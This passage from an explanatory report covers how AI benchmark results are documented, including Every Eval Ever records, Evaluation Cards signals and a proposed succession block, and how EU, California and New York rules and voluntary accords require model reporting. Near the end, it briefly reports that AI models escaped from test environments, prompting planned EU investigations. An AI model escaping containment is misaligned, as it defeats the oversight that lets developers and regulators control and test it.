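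The sample cards also show how a form can introduce errors. When Dhar and colleagues couldn't find out how a developer had prompted its model, they put the score in the column for "Alternative Prompting", so readers can't tell an unusual prompt from an unknown one. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base lists a score of 81.2% on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions. Base models have not yet been trained to do that, so the score may well belong to the chat version of Qwen3-4B.

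An Eval Factsheet has 27 questions, some mandatory and some optional, about who made the benchmark, what it measures, what data it uses, how the scoring works and how reliable it is. A developer could cite the same factsheet in the cards for several model generations. One question is whether the benchmark is static or changes over time, which matters because old scores on a changing benchmark may not be comparable with new ones. The sample factsheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, is wrong or at least confusing on this point. Bordes and colleagues describe a set of 80 questions but classify the benchmark as dynamic, with a "continuous arena". They may have confused it with Chatbot Arena, a related project.

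### One score as an Every Eval Ever record

Every Eval Ever stores each run as a JSON file, a text format with named fields. The fields fall into five blocks: the source of the result, the model, the configuration, the results and, optionally, data on each question. Reuel and colleagues reproduce an example, the HELM leaderboard's record for GPT-4o, which contains the scores of a November 2024 snapshot on several benchmarks. The table shows the entries for MMLU-Pro.

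| Block | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Organization | CRFM, the Stanford center behind HELM |
| | Relationship to the model's developer | Third party |
| | Origin of the data | Documentation, such as a leaderboard or paper |
| Model | Identifier | openai/gpt-4o-2024-11-20 |
| | Serving provider | "unknown" |
| Configuration | Testing software | HELM, version "unknown" |
| | Temperature | Empty |
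| | Maximum output length | Empty |
| Results | Benchmark | MMLU-Pro |
| | Metric | Correct answers after step-by-step reasoning, from 0 to 1, higher is better |
| | Score | 0.713 |
| | Uncertainty | Empty |
| Per-question data | Link to a separate file | Empty |

The record identifies the exact snapshot, which many launch tables don't, but the settings are only in HELM's own files. Such gaps are common. Weighting the database's 31 source formats equally, Batzner and colleagues found that an average of 23% of records give the temperature and 27% give the serving provider.

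The metric fields prevent a different kind of mistake. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Testers calculate it by dividing the model's total prediction error by the length of the text and taking the exponential:

perplexity = e^(total error / length)

Some programs calculate perplexity per token and others per word. For one text, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, although the total error was the same. If a developer reported the old model's perplexity per word and the new model's per token, the new model would seem much better even if the two were identical.

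Per-question data can reveal problems that no setting would show. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three older open models and compared the results with the official ones. On Entity-Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item, the rerun and the official version each had 1,000 examples with the same ID numbers, but none of the examples matched. The input files, random seed and HELM instructions were identical, but a newer version of a data-processing library put the rows in a different order, so the program picked different product pairs.

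The researchers noticed this because each entry in the per-question file includes a hash of the question and its answer. Without the hashes, a developer who updated its software between two releases could test the old and new models on different questions without realizing it.

### The path from benchmark family to metric

Evaluation Cards are an attempt to make sense of thousands of such records. One obstacle is that people write the same model's name in different ways. Every Eval Ever's list of the most-tested models shows "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" as two models with about 600 runs each. Reuel and colleagues use software to match these variants and then give every score a path with five levels.

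| Level | Meaning | GPT-4o example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MMLU |
| Composite | A collection with a joint presentation, if there is one | HELM Capabilities |
| Benchmark | One set of tasks with a scoring method | MMLU-Pro |
| Split | A part of the benchmark, such as algebra or Python tasks | None |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Correct answers after step-by-step reasoning |

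This path follows the published definitions, but the stored record lists HELM Capabilities as the family, so the software doesn't yet apply the levels consistently.

The path makes vague claims easier to check. For example, "GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH" refers to a result from Artificial Analysis for the advanced part of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. If a developer reported the advanced part for one model and all 500 problems for the next, the two scores would have different paths, and readers would see that the scores cover different sets of problems. The software also separates averages from the results they summarize. The GPT-4o record includes a "mean score" of 0.634, which the software labels as a summary and leaves out of its rankings.

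Different versions of a model can also share a name. The software lists the November 2024 snapshot as "GPT-4o" and keeps the date in a separate field. If one organization tested an early snapshot and another tested a later one, an improvement between the two could look like conflicting results for a single model.

### The four signals

The software calculates four signals from the records.

The **Reproducibility** signal flags any result reported without at least one of the minimum settings from the researchers' audit. It flags GPT-4o's MMLU-Pro score because the temperature and maximum output length are missing. The signal doesn't require reasoning effort to be reported, although that setting can determine which of two model generations scores higher.

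**Completeness** is the average score over 28 fields, most of which describe the benchmark. A field scores 1 if it is filled in and 0 if not, and a field with two of its four parts filled in scores 0.5. The audit's median of 10.7% corresponds to 3 of the 28 fields.

**Provenance** shows whether a score comes from the model's developer or someone else, whether more than one party has reported it, and what risks are associated with the benchmark.

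**Comparability** shows whether scores for the same model, benchmark and metric disagree. The software flags them if

(highest score − lowest score) / (top of the scale − bottom of the scale) > 0.05

On a scale from 0 to 100%, this means a gap of more than 5 points. The software applies the rule both to one party's results under different settings and to results from different parties. (As written, the formula for different parties would count all independent testers as one party. But Reuel and colleagues also report disagreements between independent organizations, so the software apparently treats them separately.)

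Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the 5% rule ignores sampling error. To see how much this matters, suppose two organizations each run the same model once on the same questions with the same settings. As in Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. With *n* questions, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is √(1/(3*n*)).

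| Questions | Typical gap from chance alone (standard deviation) | Probability of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.5 points | 63% |
| 198 | 4.1 points | 24% |
| 12,000 | 0.5 points | Practically zero |

The software would usually report a disagreement where there is none on a contest with 30 questions. It would also miss a 3-point gap on a benchmark with 12,000 questions, though chance almost certainly can't explain a gap that large. The rule uses only the highest and lowest scores, so popular models, which have more reported scores, get flagged more often. If five organizations each ran the model once on the 198 questions, the top and bottom scores would differ by almost 7 points on average from chance alone.

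A fixed threshold also works poorly for safety tests. If one tester finds that a model handles 99% of harmful requests safely and another finds 95%, the second tester's rate of harmful answers is five times the first's, but the software shows no disagreement. A better rule would compare the gap with its standard error and, near the ends of the scale, also consider the ratio of failures. Every Eval Ever already has fields for standard errors and confidence intervals, so the main obstacle is that testers rarely fill them in.

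Reuel and colleagues present the signals in two ways. Researchers see which settings are missing or differ, while policymakers see a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The sentence probably helps readers with little time, but a 5-point rule with no error bars is most likely to mislead those who see only that sentence.

### What the formats record about succession

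To compare a model with its predecessor, a reader needs to know whether the developer tested both under the same conditions, what has changed since the last report, and why any earlier tests are missing. None of the five formats has fields for all of this information, and most cover none of it.

Of the proposed standards, Audit Cards come closest to supporting comparison between successive models. Under this proposal, auditors should state whether they will repeat the test and give obsolescence criteria, meaning changes that would make their findings out of date, such as substantial further training or a new use for the model. None of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined included such criteria. Even with them, readers would know when an old finding had expired but not how the new model compared with the old one.

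The "superseded_by" field in Every Eval Ever links a faulty record to its correction, not a model to its successor. Contributors may not overwrite an accepted record, but they can add a new one and keep the original, or mark the original as retracted and give a reason. This history helps readers compare model generations because they can see when someone has changed an old model's score, which is often impossible with a model card that the developer edits online.

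Evaluation Cards have a field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, deprecated or replaced by a newer version. The software can't fill in this field automatically, and as of June 2026 nobody had filled it in for any benchmark. Even a complete entry would not include results from a matched test of the old and new versions. EvalCards describe one model at a time, and Eval Factsheets describe a benchmark without reference to any particular model.

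A succession block could fill this gap. The table uses real cases from Anthropic and OpenAI as examples.

| Field | What it would contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | Exact identifier and a link to its record | Claude Fable 5, for Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Matched results | Both scores and, if possible, the standard error of the difference | AutomationBench: 17.1% and 31.4% |
| Differences in conditions | Every setting that wasn't the same | When safeguards interrupted a task, Fable 5 got a zero, but another Claude model took over from Fable 5.1 |
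| Size of the effect | Number of tasks affected, or a rerun without the difference | Not published |
| Changes since the last report | New benchmark versions, harnesses, judges or risk thresholds | Terminal-Bench 3.0 replaced by 4.0, with longer time limits |
| Dropped tests | Last scores, reason and replacement | SWE-bench Verified: faulty tasks and memorized solutions, replaced by SWE-bench Pro |

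A developer that had not tested the predecessor under the same conditions would have to say so, and readers would know not to subtract one score from the other.

Adding such a block would take little work. Every run in Every Eval Ever already has a unique number, so a matched result needs only the two runs' numbers and a list of differences. The project's maintainers can approve optional fields without a formal process, but a new field in Evaluation Cards needs a written proposal, 21 days for comments and no unresolved objection from the steering group.

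Software could produce part of the block by listing benchmarks on which a developer reported results for the old model but not the new one. Only the developer can explain why it dropped a test, which may have been because the test was saturated or because the new model did badly.

### Disputes over standardization

One dispute is whether a database should reject a score that comes without its settings. Batzner and colleagues accept such scores to avoid losing existing evidence, and users can filter out records that lack what they need. But this gives testers little reason to record more. Required fields don't necessarily solve this, because Every Eval Ever requires the version of the testing software but accepts "unknown", as in the GPT-4o record.

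It would make sense to accept partial records of old results but require full settings from anyone submitting a new test of their own, since they have the settings at hand. Each empty field should come with a reason, because "the tester didn't publish it", "nobody copied it" and "it doesn't apply" mean different things to someone deciding whether to trust a comparison.

People also disagree about how often a form should change. A fixed form lets readers compare reports from different years, but testing methods change quickly, and the reproducibility signal already looks dated. Anthropic's newest API version doesn't allow temperature settings, so a tester who uses it has no temperature to record, and the software would flag the result unless the tester looked up the default and entered it.

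Reuel and colleagues warn that their format could entrench one view of a complete report, based mostly on work about English-language tests and leading models. Both data projects number the versions of their formats to try to balance stability and change. In Every Eval Ever, old records remain valid when a new version adds fields. Evaluation Cards requires at least 90 days in which both versions work whenever the meaning of an existing field changes. This works well for individual records, but completeness scores are harder to keep comparable, because adding fields to the form lowers the score of every benchmark that hasn't been updated.

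A third objection is that forms take time, which small teams don't have. Staufer and colleagues concede that their checklist could be hard for small organizations to use, or for anyone running urgent tests. Dhar and colleagues reply to this sort of concern by insisting that cards be easy to write and never require expensive extra tests. Reuel and colleagues go further and argue that forms filled in by hand have rarely caught on, so software should gather the information.

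Batzner and colleagues provide conversion programs for three common testing tools, HELM, Inspect and lm-eval-harness, but a team with its own agent harness would have to write one. Small teams may gain the most from shared records because they can least afford to repeat other people's tests. The researchers estimate that rerunning the roughly 230,000 results in their database with a mid-priced model and an AI judge would cost about $221,000, or 96 cents per result. This estimate is based on short questions and answers, and agent tests would cost far more.

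The most serious objection is that developers could game the standards. A report can be long and complete even if the test it describes is poor. Staufer and colleagues would give full marks for review to a report in which the developer admits there was no review and explains why. That is reasonable in a measure of openness, but a company could advertise the score as a measure of safety. Reuel and colleagues call this safetywashing and avoid grades and pass marks for that reason, but they still publish a completeness percentage, which anyone can use to make a ranking.

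A developer could also run ten tests and submit only the best five. The automatic checks in Every Eval Ever can confirm that a file has the right format, but not that the score is true or that no other scores exist. The label "third party" also comes from whoever submits the record. Evaluation Cards have a field for a link to a preregistration, a public plan written before the test, which would expose missing results, but no benchmark in the audit had one. Gaming is a good reason to distrust completeness scores, but not to reject the formats, since a developer can leave out bad results just as easily without them. A field for dropped tests would at least make some omissions visible.

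### Adoption

Every Eval Ever has grown quickly, but mostly by collecting results that were already public. By May 2026, it held more than 200,000 results from over a hundred contributions. About 71% came from alphaXiv, a site built around research papers, and another 12% from Hugging Face.

Neither June paper gives any sign that a leading developer regularly submits its own records. The sources listed in Every Eval Ever include Google DeepMind, with 108 runs, and ByteDance's Seed team, with 261, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. These entries show only where the results came from, since volunteers can copy a company's published scores into the database. Some smaller developers are more involved. Writer used its own software to test Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA-Diamond, and the database records the score of 84.3%. Employees of Writer and IBM, which both make models, also co-wrote the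 Every Eval Ever paper.

There is less evidence that people use the other formats. The papers on EvalCards and Eval Factsheets each contain three sample cards, all written by the researchers. Reuel and colleagues report favorable comments from interviews with about a dozen testers and policy specialists, one of whom called the time saved "huge". But they recruited these people through their own networks and have not yet systematically studied whether the cards help readers.

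Hugging Face could bring reporting closer to where people choose models. Its Community Evals feature displays benchmark scores on the pages of open models and lets other users contribute results. Reuel and colleagues are also working to integrate Evaluation Cards with the site. Neither would much improve reporting on closed models such as Claude and GPT, whose developers publish on their own sites.

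The effort required is probably not stopping the leading developers. A developer that runs its tests in Inspect could already convert its logs automatically, including the answer to every question. It would still have to decide to publish the converted logs, which would let outsiders check its claims of progress question by question.

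## What laws and public commitments require developers to report

Large AI developers have to document new models under European Union and California law, and New York's rules take effect on January 1, 2027. None of these laws requires a developer to publish results for a new model and its predecessor from the same test. The EU comes closest, because companies that sign its Code of Practice must explain to a regulator how a new model differs from the others they sell, though the public may never see that explanation.

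| Regime | What developers report | When they update it | Who may read it | Can a reader compare a model with its predecessor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | Identity, size, training and data | When the information changes | Regulators on request, and in part companies that build on the model | Size and training only |
| EU Safety and Security Model Report | Tests for severe risks, test methods, safeguards | After material changes, and usually every six months for the most capable models | The EU's AI Office, sometimes with a public summary | The AI Office largely can |
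| EU training-data summary | Broad description of the training content | No interval in the article that requires it | Everyone | Training data only, and roughly |
| California's SB 53 | Basic facts and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | With each new or substantially modified model | Everyone, after redactions | Only if the developer adds a comparison |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same as in California | As in California | As in California | As in California |
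| White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits | Minimum standards due January 31, 2027 | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate", alerts about serious incidents | No deadlines | Not yet clear | No |

### EU technical documentation

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of that part of the AI Act as of July 2026, sets out the basic duties. Anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU must keep up-to-date technical documentation that covers the training and testing process and "the results of its evaluation." National authorities and the AI Office, which oversees these models for the Commission, can request it. The developer must also give information about the model to companies that build products on it, and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two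 duties, unless they are advanced enough to count as a systemic risk.

The detailed rules narrow the duty to document test results. The European Union's *Annex XI*, which lists the minimum contents of the documentation, requires evaluation methods and results only for systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, a template that developers can use to comply, has no field for benchmark scores.

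The form is more useful for explaining a gain than for checking one, and the amount of detail depends on the reader.

| | AI Office | National authorities | Companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training computing | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
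| Training method | Description | Description | Nothing |

The top range for parameters is "more than 1 trillion". If SpaceXAI used the form for Grok 4.6, with about 1.5 trillion parameters, and Grok 4.7, with a reported 2.1 trillion, the AI Office would see an increase of 40%, while national authorities and customers would see the same range for both models. If a developer doubled its training computation from 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, national authorities would see 10²⁶ both times.

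If a developer made its model by modifying an earlier general-purpose model, it has to name the earlier model in a field that is useful to all three groups. A customer can then learn whether two generations share a base.

Companies that sign the transparency part of the Code of Practice also agree to keep old versions of this documentation for ten years after the model's release. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.1 for only one year, so regulators may be able to compare two models' documentation long after outsiders can no longer run the older model.

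Companies that build on a model can ask for more than the form contains if they need it to understand the model's abilities and limits. Signatories should normally answer within 14 days. A company deciding whether to upgrade could ask how the developer tested both generations. The developer can still withhold trade secrets and might argue that the customer doesn't need the old model's test settings to use the new one.

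The public training summary is much less detailed, and its size categories are too broad to separate most recent generations. Article 53 explicitly requires developers to keep the technical documentation up to date, but not the summary. SpaceXAI updated its summary anyway.

### The EU's Safety and Security Model Report

For systemic-risk models, signatories also write a Safety and Security Model Report. In it, they must describe the model's architecture, capabilities, behavior and training, and how these differ from those of their other models on the market. They must also report every test result relevant to systemic risks, along with the tasks, scoring and elicitation. The full rules are in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition of the Code.

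The AI Office should get more information than the public in several ways. It receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, whereas Reed and colleagues found no sample questions in three public reports from spring 2025. Signatories must also state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their reasons for accepting the risk. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's public verdict on Mythos 5.2 lacked a very similar statement.

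The company should give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on sale, redacting only what national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version without delay.

Signatories must update a report when something seriously undermines their case for accepting the risk, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will follow within a month. Each update includes a version number, a date and a list of changes, which would also be useful in public system cards.

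With two such reports, the AI Office can check whether a developer tested the old and new models in the same way. But the Code doesn't require a developer to retest the old model when it changes a test. If the elicitation differed, the AI Office would know not to trust the gap between the scores, but it would need new tests to measure the true gap.

Developers must publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details. They don't have to publish one if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that meets the Code's safety criteria. This exemption could cover many point releases. A developer that uses it must justify the comparison to the AI Office but does not have to publish that comparison.

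### Who has signed the Code, and how the EU can enforce the Act

The Code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act but can show this in another adequate way, so their documentation may be harder to compare with that of signatories.

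The rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers started a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

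Developers have until August 2027 to comply with the EU's documentation rules for models released before August 2025. Some of these models will be withdrawn by then. Anthropic has already withdrawn Claude Opus 4 from its own platforms, so the EU documentation for it may never exist.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The report must give the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps they took under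 their own safety framework. Developers can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card.

A developer could meet these requirements without mentioning the previous model or publishing any benchmark scores. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the original for five years and describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. The requirement to explain redactions helps less than it could, because a developer that never included the harness or the number of runs hasn't redacted anything and doesn't have to explain the omission.

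The rule on safety frameworks is more useful for comparing model generations. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Readers should therefore be able to see when a developer has reworded a risk threshold, but the developer doesn't have to apply the new wording to older models.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's reporting rules. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must count both the original training and later fine-tuning toward that threshold, so a point release isn't exempt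 just because its additional training falls below it.

Both laws leave it to large developers to explain, in their own frameworks, when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. Two companies could therefore make similar updates, and only one might publish a new report.

Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban could cover a claim that a new model is less likely than its predecessor to help someone build a weapon, but it wouldn't cover a launch table of coding scores in which the new model used more reasoning effort than its predecessor.

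New York lawmakers call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" in their legislative findings, but the law has no standard format for test results. A new office in the Department of Financial Services could change that, because the law lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements. For instance, the office could ask developers to test the previous model under the same conditions as the new one, at least for catastrophic risks, without new legislation.

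The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026) reports that the attorney general set up an AI enforcement unit in November.

### Compliance so far

There is little evidence yet on how well developers comply. The best-known late documents, such as the Gemini 2.5 Pro card published three weeks after the model, date from before these rules. California now requires the report by the day of release, so a similar delay would probably break the law if the model was large enough. New York's law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but it would be hard to argue that this covers a model anyone can use for ordinary work, even if the developer calls the release experimental, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

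The Commission may soon use its new powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly this month. The reported concern is how the companies contain and test models, not a missing or late document, and it follows escapes from test environments that both had disclosed.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

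Neither state requires outside audits. New York's original bill did, but lawmakers dropped the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Audits returned in September 2026 as a voluntary commitment, when President Trump and six companies agreed on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding" and says federal legislation could follow. Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), sees it largely as an invitation to the companies to police themselves.

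Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are due to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

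It is not yet clear whether the auditors will examine evaluation methods or whether the companies will publish the findings. An audit of internal controls normally checks whether a company follows its own procedures. It could confirm that a developer ran every safety test it had promised, but miss that the new model was tested with a better harness than the old one. To support a comparison, the auditors would need test records for both models and instructions to check that the test conditions matched.

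The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 9, is weaker on reporting. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). An alert might reveal a problem that a system card missed, but it wouldn't show whether the previous model had it too.

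### Confidential or public disclosure

Readers of the system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can't tell whether Anthropic put the same effort into eliciting dangerous abilities from both models. Anthropic has signed the Code, so the AI Office should be able to find out from the two Model Reports. The AI Office could then compare the models officially, but outsiders couldn't repeat or criticize the comparison. The AI Act's confidentiality rules could also make it hard for the AI Office to explain its conclusion in public.

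The main argument for confidential reporting is that it lets regulators get details that companies would otherwise withhold, such as how much compute they used for training. Confidentiality also protects the tests. If companies published five samples from every evaluation with every model release, some of the samples would end up in training data, and a few could help someone build a weapon.

Confidential reports can still reach more than one regulator. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange them through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. New York's law lets the new office share incident reports and summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and exempts both from public records requests.

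One reason to publish is that outsiders have found errors. OpenAI reported a tie between o1 and o3 on the virology test, but SecureBio's later run overturned that result. A regulator with many reports to read could easily have accepted the tie. These regimes also focus on severe risks, so a customer couldn't use even a thorough official comparison to decide whether to upgrade, and a forecaster couldn't use it to measure how fast coding ability is improving.

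The case for publication is stronger for most of the details that a comparison needs because, like most items on STREAM's checklist, they are safe to publish. If some details are not safe to publish, the regulator or auditor who sees them could at least state publicly whether the developer tested both model generations in the same way. Neither the Code nor the two state laws require such a statement.
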